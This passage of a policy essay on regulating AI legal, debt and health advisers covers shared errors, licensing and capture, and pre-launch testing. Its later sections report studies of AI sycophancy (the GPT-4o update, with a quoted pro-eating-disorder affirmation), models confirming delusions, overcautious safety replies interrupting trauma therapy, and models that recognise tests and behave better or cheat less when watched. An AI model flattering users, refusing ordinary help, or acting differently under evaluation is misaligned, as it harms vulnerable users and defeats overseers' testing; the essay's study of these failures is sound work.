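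Tests of personal financial advice are harder to find. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested a related skill, applying rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. Insurance policies and pension schemes often contain such rules. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented set of rules. The researchers then asked the seven questions it had missed again, ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. Their company benefits from such results because it offers a rule-based alternative to language models, but repeating the questions was a good way to distinguish a fixed error from bad luck.

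### A thousand human advisers or one system

In a hypothetical year, a million people seek advice about debt claims. If 1,000 human advisers each handle 1,000 of them, the advisers get 2% of the cases wrong, independently of one another. If one AI system advises everybody instead, it gets only 1% wrong, but all its mistakes are of one kind. It never warns people with very old debts, who make up 1% of users, that a small payment may revive the creditor's right to sue.

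| | Consultations | Wrong advice from 1,000 people | Wrong advice from one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with very old debts | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 19,800 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

If every mistake costs its victim $500, the human advisers cause $10 million of harm and the system causes half as much. But someone with a very old debt has a 2% chance of bad advice from a human adviser and a 100% chance from the system.

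The total also depends on which mistakes are expensive. Suppose the system's one mistake, reviving an old debt, costs the debtor $3,000 and every other mistake still costs $500. The system now causes $30 million of harm and the human advisers $10.5 million. The system does more total harm than the advisers, despite making half as many errors, if its mistake costs more than about $1,010, roughly twice as much as an ordinary mistake.

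A second opinion is also less likely to catch a mistake. If human advisers each get 2% of cases wrong, independently of one another, two of them will both be wrong in one case in 2,500. Someone with an old debt who asks the AI system again gets the same answer, as does someone who asks another charity's adviser built on the same model with the same gap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared decision rule can look best to each organisation yet leave society worse off than varied and less precise judgments. If every debt charity sensibly chose the most accurate model, their clients would have no independent adviser to consult.

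Shared errors are also harder to insure. The human advisers' yearly total of mistakes would rarely differ from 20,000 by more than about 300. A system might make no mistakes for nine years and then mislead 100,000 people in the tenth after a bad update. That averages 10,000 a year, the same as in the example, but the insurer would have to pay all the claims at once.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because human advisers often learn from the same textbooks and struggle with the same cases. If half of the advisers had never heard of the rule on old debts, about 5,000 people in that group would get bad advice. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about models, which may all fail a question because it is hard. AI systems also vary more than the example assumes. When Xiao and colleagues asked their questions twice, ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent clinical advice on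 94% of them and Grok 4.1 on about 85%. A fair comparison would measure how often people and systems fail each group of users, rather than assume that human errors are scattered.

### Finding the mistake and correcting it

The main advantage of a shared mistake is that it can be corrected everywhere at once. If the charity adds the rule on old debts to the adviser's library, and the adviser applies it, the next user gets the right advice. Preventing the human advisers' 20,000 mistakes would mean retraining 1,000 people whose errors had little in common.

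How much a correction helps depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. The system misadvises about 27 people a day, so a correction after a month limits the number affected to roughly 820, a tiny fraction of the total for human advisers. If the correction takes a year, about 10,000 people will have been misadvised.

Suppose one in 200 of the people affected complains, and an investigator needs five similar complaints to recognise a pattern. If all the complaints go to one office, it will have five after about five weeks. If instead 20 charities of equal size use the same system and don't share their complaints, each will wait about two years for its fifth, and by then the system will have misadvised 20,000 people.

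A correction can also make matters worse. Simpson and colleagues rewrote their instructions to stop Claude Opus 4.6 from wrongly rejecting eligible applicants. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also wrongly accepted 20 applicants, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared, though the model's name was the same and no change had been announced. An unannounced change could just as easily introduce a new fault.

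A correction doesn't help people who have already received bad advice unless someone tells them about it. The deployer would have to search its records for users with old debts and contact them, preferably before they paid their creditors.

### Testing, early limits and incident reports

Professional licensing relies on errors being spread among many practitioners. If one solicitor in 1,000 is incompetent, a regulator can remove her while the other 999 keep working, so examiners can tolerate letting a few weak candidates through. They must be stricter with a single AI system that will handle a million consultations, because wrongly admitting it affects everyone it advises.

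An overall pass mark is particularly unsuitable because the system in the example would score 99% and pass almost any exam. A better test would set separate pass marks for the situations in which mistakes do the most harm. It would also include observing members of the public using the adviser, as Bean and colleagues did. Sycophancy would need its own tests.

Random testing needs few cases to find common flaws but many to find rare ones. If one person in 100 has an old debt, examiners need about 300 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of including even one such person. For a situation that arises once in 10,000 consultations, they need about 30,000. Examiners can write cases for the dangers they know about, but some flaws will appear only after many people have used the service.

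That is a good reason to limit the number of users at first. If the regulator capped the adviser at 10,000 consultations in its first month, the flaw would reach about 100 people instead of more than 800. If only one affected user in 200 complains, the month would probably pass without a complaint, so somebody would also have to read the conversations to find the flaw. A random sample of 300 should include about three people with old debts, and a debt lawyer would probably spot the missing warning.

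A cap also keeps useful advice from people waiting for it, so the regulator should lift the cap as soon as reviewers have read enough conversations, not on a fixed date. The same limit makes sense after a major update, when the deployer could give the new model to one user in a hundred and keep everyone else on the old one.

Incident reports would help catch the flaws that remain. Companies must monitor medicines after approval, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that AI health advice has no comparable system. The rules could require a deployer to tell one authority about any serious harm, and about any dangerous answer it has managed to reproduce. The report would need to name the underlying model and version so that the authority could warn other organisations using it.

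Many deployers won't learn what happened to their users, and those that look hardest will have the most to report. If a regulator treated a high number of reports as proof of a bad service, it would discourage deployers from looking. It would do better to penalise deployers for hiding known faults, and to compare their reports with a sample of their conversations with users.

These measures needn't burden small organisations much. A charity that advises 500 tenants a year would never reach a cap of 10,000 consultations a month, and it could report an incident on a short form. It would also receive warnings when larger deployers found faults in the model it uses, and it could hardly afford to look for those faults itself.

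## Do entry controls protect the public or the incumbents?

Strict entry controls could benefit two groups already in the market. Lawyers, doctors and therapists would face less competition from software, and large AI companies could pay for an approval that small deployers can't afford. The two groups often want different things, since a law that reserves legal advice for lawyers shuts out OpenAI as well as start-ups. A group's gain doesn't prove that a rule is bad, because the same rule can protect both patients and doctors' incomes.

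### What licensing does in other occupations

About one in five employed working-age Americans holds an occupational licence, but states disagree about which jobs need one. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, and Wisconsin doesn't. Using such differences, Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated that licensing an occupation raised its average wages by 15% and cut employment in it by 29%.

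They had no direct measure of quality, so they inferred it from what customers would pay. Customers valued licensed work more, but the extra value covered only about 80% of the rise in price. Workers' higher wages made up for only about 60% of what the required training cost them. Licensing destroyed about 12% of the combined value that workers and customers got from the occupation, and workers bore most of the loss. Existing workers may still support a new licence because states often exempt them from its requirements, leaving newcomers to bear the cost.

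These estimates don't apply directly to doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses both professions, leaving no unlicensed states for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licences more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern held for doctors and lawyers, licensing would raise what customers were willing to pay them by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. That is an extrapolation, but it is a reason not to cite the 12% loss as evidence against licensing medicine or law.

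Licensing would also affect supply differently for AI. It reduces the number of dental assistants partly because each must spend time training, but one approved AI adviser could serve a whole state. The greater danger is that only a few companies would remain, with little pressure to keep prices low or serve unusual groups of users.

Customers don't always pay much attention to licences. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a platform where people hire tradesmen for home improvements. Customers responded more to a tradesman's reviews than to whether the platform had verified his licence. This may not hold for legal advice, because customers can seldom judge its quality.

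### Who complains about unlicensed practice

In the 1970s a legal aid office in New Haven had so many divorce cases that it accepted new ones only one day a month. Private lawyers charged the equivalent of $2,000 to $3,000 to complete three forms and attend a hearing that lasted four minutes on average. When the office prepared a do-it-yourself kit, local bar officials threatened to file charges of unlicensed practice, and the office gave up. Deborah Rhode, then a student intern there, later studied how states enforce these rules.

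Rhode and Ricca surveyed enforcement officials in 42 states and the District of Columbia for *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014). Lawyers made more than half of the complaints about unlicensed practice in 13 of the 31 jurisdictions that gave figures, while clients and consumers did so in only eight. These figures count jurisdictions, so they don't show lawyers' share of all complaints nationally. Utah's working group cites the survey, along with another article, for the broader claim that lawyers report unlicensed practice more often than consumers do.

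Of the officials, 84% considered unlicensed practice a threat to the public, but 69% couldn't recall a case of serious injury in the past year. Nearly all of those who recalled one described immigration fraud, in which a client typically paid a large sum and got nothing. The ethics counsel of Virginia's state bar conceded that the bar hadn't been able to prove any harm from nonlawyers preparing routine documents. The bar still regarded companies like LegalZoom as practising law without a licence.

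A lawyer's complaint can be self-interested and still correct. Lawyers see the advertisements and sometimes have to repair the damage, while an undocumented immigrant who has lost her savings may be afraid to approach any authority. A regulator should investigate such complaints but look for evidence of harm before it shuts a service down.

Markovich (2025), in *Scaling Justice*, would go further and require regulators to prove with data that legal technology causes harm before they restrict it. She heads a trade association for companies that sell such tools. Her proposal would have stopped the New Haven bar, but it would also let a company escape restriction if its users never discover that it gave them bad advice. A regulator could reasonably ask the company to supply some of the data.

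### How a fixed cost favours large deployers

Suppose approval costs $200,000 a year, including new tests whenever the model changes, and every deployer earns $2 per user after its running costs. One large deployer has two million users, and 40 small ones have 25,000 each.

| | Large deployer | Each small deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000,000 | 25,000 |
| Earnings before approval costs | $4,000,000 | $50,000 |
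| Cost of approval | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of approval per user | $0.10 | $8 |
| Result | $3,800,000 profit | $150,000 loss |

A deployer needs 100,000 users to break even, so all 40 small ones close. If half of their million users move to the large deployer, it earns another $1 million and finishes with $4.8 million, $800,000 more than before the rule. It therefore has good reason to support a rule that costs it $200,000. The other 500,000 users are left without an adviser. This can happen even if nobody lobbied for the rule and every official who wrote it cared only about safety.

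The best evidence on approval costs comes from medical devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites averages of $24 million for an FDA clearance and $75 million for full approval. The figures come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had some reason to report high costs. An AI adviser might cost much less to test than an implant, but a charity could not afford $24 million, which would be a minor expense for a company the size of OpenAI.

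Being first is also expensive. Ariel Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than those that followed. She put the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Having to pay staff for seven extra months without sales is an obvious reason for a start-up to let another company go first, though small companies may have other reasons too.

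Rogers studied the effects of the FDA relaxing its rules for some established types of device. After the FDA moved moderate-risk devices from its strictest class to the middle one, entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600%. Such percentages can exaggerate the change because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, put the increase at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5, and about 30% of them came from new entrants. When the FDA moved lower-risk devices from the middle class to the lightest, the number of new entrants rose by 72%, and outpatient procedures that used the devices became 32% cheaper.

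Serious injuries and malfunctions didn't rise significantly after the first change, although Fiedler describes those results as mixed and somewhat noisy. Both fell after the second change. But the industry already understood these devices' faults, and Rogers warns that relaxing the rules before that point can increase risk. An AI adviser on debt or depression is more like a new device than a well-understood one such as ventilator tubing.

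The benefits of testing can also justify its costs. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices in Europe and the United States and found signs that stricter American testing produced valuable information about the products. The fixed-cost calculation above leaves out the value of such information. If half of the 40 small advisers were dangerous, closing those 20 would be a benefit, but the fee would close the other 20 as well.

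### What AI companies have asked for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In September 2026 OpenAI supported a plan for mandatory safety reviews by outside auditors, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

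Anthropic has been more consistent in asking for regulation, and rivals and politicians have been suspicious of its motives. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that a leaked draft of an AI bill from the company caused a backlash in October. On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Anthropic's chief executive had again urged the government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier AI companies, the builders of the most powerful models. The proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

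These proposals mostly concern developers. A debt charity that used Anthropic's model wouldn't need its own approval under a rule for frontier companies, though it might later have fewer models to choose from if the rule discouraged new developers. Federal legislation could still affect advice indirectly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could remove some state controls on therapy chatbots.

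The technology industry has mostly lobbied against controls on advice. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, opposed New York's chatbot bill, arguing that it would stop chatbots from providing basic information and expose their operators to frivolous lawsuits (Clark, 2026, *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*). This doesn't fit the simplest theory of capture, in which large companies ask for licences to keep out small ones. That is probably because general-purpose chatbots already answer legal and medical questions without a licence, so their owners would have to pay for something they can now do for free. They would gain more from a licence that applied only to specialised advisers. Markovich complains that regulators already concentrate on small companies that sell legal help while leaving the big chatbots alone.

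### Utah's medical board

In April 2026, Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's prescription pilot, whose launch in January had surprised the board. The state refused (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*).

On safety, the board argued that software might renew a drug without knowing something important about the patient. Its members also had reasons to object that were unrelated to safety, because doctors earn money from appointments at which they renew prescriptions, and a licensing board loses power when another agency can waive its rules.

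One way to tell whether an objection protects the public or incumbents is to ask whether better safeguards would answer it. In May the state's AI office itself proposed tighter rules for several drugs, so the critics had found a real problem. But doctors were still reviewing every renewal when the board asked for the suspension, so stopping the pilot would have prevented little immediate harm. If safety was the board's only concern, it could have asked the state to keep that review until Doctronic fixed the gaps.

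The AI office wasn't neutral either, because it had negotiated the agreement with Doctronic and a suspension would have embarrassed it. Neither body alone was well placed to judge the pilot.

### New York's chatbot bill

State senator Kristen Gonzalez, the sponsor of New York's bill, defended it on safety grounds. A person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice commits a crime, and Gonzalez (2026) argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that invents a medical licence. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the memo accompanying her bill relied on warnings about chatbots that pose as therapists. The warnings came from psychologists, who are well qualified to give them but also compete with the chatbots.

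The bill's original wording went far beyond impersonation. It also covered fields as harmless as interior design, where a ban on unlicensed advice protects decorators, whether or not that was the intent.

The New York State Bar Association's technology committee supported the bill but objected to its breadth. It wanted the legislature to start with professions where health, safety or constitutional rights were most directly at stake. That position is consistent with concern only for the public, but also with concern for lawyers' incomes, because law would probably have stayed on the shorter list.

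Business groups had their own interests. In April, the Business Council of New York State asked the legislature in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) to limit the bill to impersonation and to consider a safe harbour for AI products that identify themselves as AI, claim no licence and direct users to a professional. A chatbot that met those three conditions would be protected even if it told a tenant to ignore his court papers.

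Four weeks later the Senate limited the bill to impersonation and removed users' right to sue. The Council wasn't the only critic, so the timing doesn't prove that its lobbying caused the change. The narrower ban fits Gonzalez's safety reason better. Removing the right to sue is harder to justify on that ground, because she had argued that people should be able to seek damages.

### When companies write the weak rules

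Companies can capture a regulator by persuading it to ask for very little, though critics of licensing usually worry about rules that are too strict. Utah's proposed exemption for legal technology shows how this might happen. The company SixFifty already gives its users nearly the same notices that the Utah Supreme Court draft would require. The draft correctly presents companies' existing use of disclaimers as a sign that the industry could adopt the rule, but that existing use also means some companies would escape the threat of prosecution by doing almost nothing new.

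The working group had eleven members, including court officials, lawyers, a computer scientist and the chief executive of ZAF Legal. None is listed as a representative of tenants, debtors or other users. The group did hear from a legal aid lawyer, and its members may have chosen disclaimers because they want more people to get help. But someone who had lost a case after bad advice might have asked why the draft doesn't ban liability waivers.

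Companies like disclaimers less when the law requires them without offering anything in return. In 2026, New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against the bill, and that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November. Hochul objected that it also covered artistic content that nobody expects to be factual. Her objection to the bill's scope is reasonable, but it wouldn't apply to a warning limited to legal or medical advice.

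A strict licence can also protect its holder from lawsuits. Full FDA approval blocks many injury claims under state law, and clearance used to give substantial protection too. Injuries fell after the FDA lifted its requirements for some devices, and Rogers suggests this was partly because manufacturers lost this protection and took more care. The improvement came mainly from larger firms, which have more to lose in court than a small firm that can go bankrupt. A large AI company might therefore want a licence as much to limit lawsuits from its users as to keep out rivals.

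### Which controls are easiest to capture?

The table shows how each group could use the four controls to its advantage.

| Control | How a profession could use it | How a large AI company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | It has little chance, because officials can't refuse a service | It could press for a filing that asks little and gives protection from prosecution |
| Registration | It could add conditions until the list works like a licence | It could get general-purpose chatbots exempted, so that only specialised rivals must register |
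| Certification | It could control the certifying body and persuade courts or funders to insist on a certificate | It could have the standard written around procedures it already follows |
| Licensing | It could set the exam or require a professional to supervise every service | It could support tests that rivals can't afford, then use the licence as a defence in court |

Licensing carries the greatest risk of excluding useful competitors, because one refusal can keep a service off the market. Notification carries almost no such risk, but a company can more easily use it to gain legal protection with little effort. Registration schemes can add requirements over time. North Carolina's open register for document software, for example, already requires a lawyer's review.

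### Making capture harder

Most of the people who decide on applications should come from outside the profession. Debt lawyers still need to write the test cases and mark the answers, because nobody else knows the law well enough, but they needn't decide whether a competitor may enter the market. The agency that recruits companies for pilots shouldn't make that decision alone either, since it wants its pilots to succeed.

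Published criteria would help small deployers most. Stern found that the FDA's delays had little to do with how novel a device was, and Smith School of Business attributes them to uncertainty about the rules. A charity that knew the pass marks could test its AI adviser before paying for an application, while a large company can hire a former official to tell it what the regulator wants. The regulator should also publish its reasons for past decisions. It should keep the test questions secret so that deployers can't train their advisers to pass them.

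A deadline like the SEC's 45 days would stop a regulator from blocking an application by ignoring it. A regulator that missed its deadline could refund the fee and publicly explain the delay. Automatic approval would be reckless for a therapy chatbot, but for less dangerous services, the regulator could let the deployer start with a small number of users.

Tiered fees would reduce the advantage of size. If approval cost each deployer 5% of its earnings instead of a flat $200,000, the large deployer in the example would still pay $200,000, but each small one would pay $2,500 and stay in business. The regulator would collect $300,000 from all 41, but assessing each one separately at $200,000 would cost $8.2 million. Lower fees therefore work only if public money covers the difference or assessments become much cheaper. To reduce the cost, a regulator could write one set of debt cases and use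 it for every applicant, so that a charity paid only for the time it took to run them.

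## Can a test before launch find alignment failures?

A regulator could use a shared set of debt cases to check whether an AI adviser gets the law right, but it would learn less about whether the adviser acts in the user's interest. The adviser might tell a frightened debtor that he can ignore his court papers, because that is what he hopes to hear. It might encourage dependence by keeping a lonely user talking for hours, or steer a borrower towards a lender that pays the deployer commission. It might also hide uncertainty by giving a firm deadline when it is unclear which state's rules apply.

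Researchers have tested for sycophancy much more than for steering or dependence. They also have a detailed account of how a large company failed to detect sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

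OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before a launch. Automated tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to each new model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

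None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had published principles against it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

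The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the trial with real users, people were again rewarding answers they liked, so the trial probably had the same bias as the training, and more flattery would have improved the result.

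OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and the company's own data. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users exposed in a weekend the sycophancy that OpenAI's tests had missed. The tests missed it largely because nobody had designed them to look for it. Researchers had been publishing tests of sycophancy since at least 2023, and a rule that required one might well have stopped the update. The rule would have had to cover updates as well as new services, because OpenAI thought this change too subtle to announce. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

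Users might not have noticed a milder version. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 9% expressed serious concern and 10% were positive about it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests that users might miss sycophancy because the model gives them evidence that fits what they already believe, so the conversation feels productive while making them too certain.

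### Longer conversations

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models against a simulated user who kept pressing for the answer he wanted. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies. Health, finance and law together made up one of the six subject areas. The models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations that tested for it. Of these failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that stopped after one question would have missed nearly all of them.

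The researchers made the scenarios difficult on purpose, so those rates don't apply to ordinary use. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and when a trial model failed only one, they kept that one.

Instructing the models to prioritise accuracy cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate from 64% to 7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 3%. A debt charity could therefore make its AI adviser much less sycophantic in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions, or undo the improvement just as quickly. A regulator would have to test the finished service, because its failure rate could be very different from that of the underlying model alone.

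Sycophancy is harder to spot in legal advice. *DLawBench* (2026) found that models may accept a client's account of a dispute and then use their legal knowledge to support it, or invent support for it. A tenant who insists that her landlord never repaired the boiler might get an impressive letter based on that claim, even if his records show that an engineer visited twice. *DLawBench* can detect this because it compares the advice with the court record, but an examiner who had read only the tenant's side might mark the letter as excellent.

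For therapeutic conversations, the choice of model makes the most difference. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16-turn conversations with people in growing distress. Each conversation had one version in which the person was only distressed and another in which they also had a delusion, such as believing that the AI was a god. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models whose weights anyone can download in 53% to 61%.

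The models recognised distress about equally often in both versions. But when the user had a delusion, the vulnerable models were much less likely to direct them to help, by a factor of up to 4.5. A regulator that tested only with sad but lucid users could approve an adviser that fails people who are losing touch with reality. A small charity might well choose one of the weaker models because it could run the model cheaply on its own computers and keep users' conversations private.

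A simple pass mark can also hide alignment failures. In tests of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that about 19% of responses passed overall but still scored high for sycophancy.

However, a sycophantic adviser may still be better than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in an experiment that consulting a measurably sycophantic model made people's decisions more accurate on average where there was a correct answer. According to the paper, sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved, which could include a family dispute or a delusion. A regulator shouldn't refuse an adviser just because a test finds some sycophancy. It should concentrate on cases where giving in to the user could lead to someone losing their home or delaying emergency care.

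### Too much caution

Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that safety training itself can harm patients. Their main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which a therapist helps the patient relive a memory until it becomes bearable. The therapist has to keep the patient's attention on the memory, even though this is distressing.

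The researchers gave four models 250 moments from such sessions. The models often interrupted the exercise by telling the patient to notice the room or breathe slowly. Three of them used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their responses, although the patient is supposed to learn that she can bear the distress without reassurance. When a patient recalled being held hostage, one model replied as if it were happening now and told the patient to follow the authorities' instructions.

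Developers may plausibly have trained models to treat any sign of distress as an emergency, but the study did not test this, because it compared finished models rather than versions with and without safety training. Other AI models scored the responses, and they agreed poorly on which ones were therapeutically appropriate. No patients took part, and the worst results come from only six scenarios at the highest level of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than the rest, accounting for only 2 of the 274 cases in which a model inappropriately brought up crisis services. This suggests that a model can be safe without making this mistake.

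Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar side effect when they told models to prioritise accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash became less sycophantic, but it failed to respond properly to users' feelings or choices in 42% of the 110 conversations that tested for this, up from 5.5%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut its sycophancy to 25% without this side effect, though the researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules. If a regulator scored only sycophancy, deployers would have a reason to build cold advisers, and people might stop confiding in them.

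### What 250 clean tests prove

Suppose the charity's adviser has 250 test conversations with anxious debtors and never gives in. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 250 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. An adviser that failed 12,000 times in every million uses would have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 250.

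A 1.2% failure rate would mean six bad conversations a year for a charity that advises 500 people annually. A service with a million users would need a much lower rate. The formula also gives the earlier figure of 30,000 cases for a flaw that arises once in 10,000 consultations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same reasoning for 100,000 samples, which give a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.003% of the time.

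The calculation assumes the test conversations are independent. If the examiner wrote ten cases and worded each one 25 ways, the adviser might handle all 25 versions of a case the same way. The 250 results would then contain little more information than ten, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

The 1.2% upper bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, that the examiner recognises every failure, and that the adviser behaves the same way with an examiner as with a user. If real users are more persistent than the actors, the true rate could be higher. If the examiner notices only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 2.4%, or 24,000 failures per million uses.

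### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the standard tests as tests, but only 5% of real ChatGPT conversations.

Suppose a model recognised 99% of the charity's test conversations as tests and behaved well in all of those, however it behaved elsewhere. Only two or three of the 250 conversations would then be evidence of how it treats real users, and three clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Thousands more tests of the same kind would make the result look more precise without removing the bias.

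That is an extreme case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested unless asked, or may not change its behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 27% of its written reasoning in one group of alignment tests and in only 1% in another.

Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when it was told in the instructions that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

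*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) that describes a more direct experiment. Researchers suppressed an internal signal that the model used to tell tests from real conversations, and its misbehaviour increased moderately.

Oversight is also becoming harder more generally. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored, according to a Chinese news summary of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Deployers can't avoid the problem by choosing a Chinese model, since Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones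 in recognising tests, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the description was correct. An examiner therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

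Most of this evidence comes from AI agents doing coding and similar tasks, so it is unclear how much an AI debt adviser would change its behaviour when tested. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's checks without needing to behave differently during them.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to reduce the problem is to build the test from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply and had a new model write another. An AI grader then counted the failures. GPT-5.2 identified these replayed conversations as tests 5% of the time, about as often as it mistook real conversations for tests.

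When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed substantially between OpenAI models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13. However, for GPT-5.4 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that every failure would remain as common as before. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low.

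That forecast concerned a fault that users could hardly have noticed. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that replaying conversations would have revealed it before release. This is good evidence that a test can find faults that users would not report, although it is only one example and the researchers already knew about the fault.

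Replaying conversations is less suited to detecting sycophancy that builds up gradually. The new model writes only one reply, after earlier ones from an older model, so the examiner can't tell whether the new model would have given in by the fifth message. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues gained little accuracy by simulating more turns. But sycophancy isn't among the 19 kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll list, so that finding may not apply to it.

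A new charity has no past conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll tried using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the resulting forecasts were typically within a factor of about three or four of the real rates. Few people in such a collection will have asked about old debts, so existing advice charities could help newcomers more by pooling their own anonymised conversations, with clients' consent.

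Concealed uncertainty was especially hard for outsiders to measure. The grader's errors on that failure roughly tripled when it couldn't see the model's reasoning. A regulator could partly compensate by leaving a vital fact, such as the date of the last payment, out of a case and checking whether the adviser asks for it. Otherwise the regulator would need the developer to share the reasoning.

### Making the deployer state its aims

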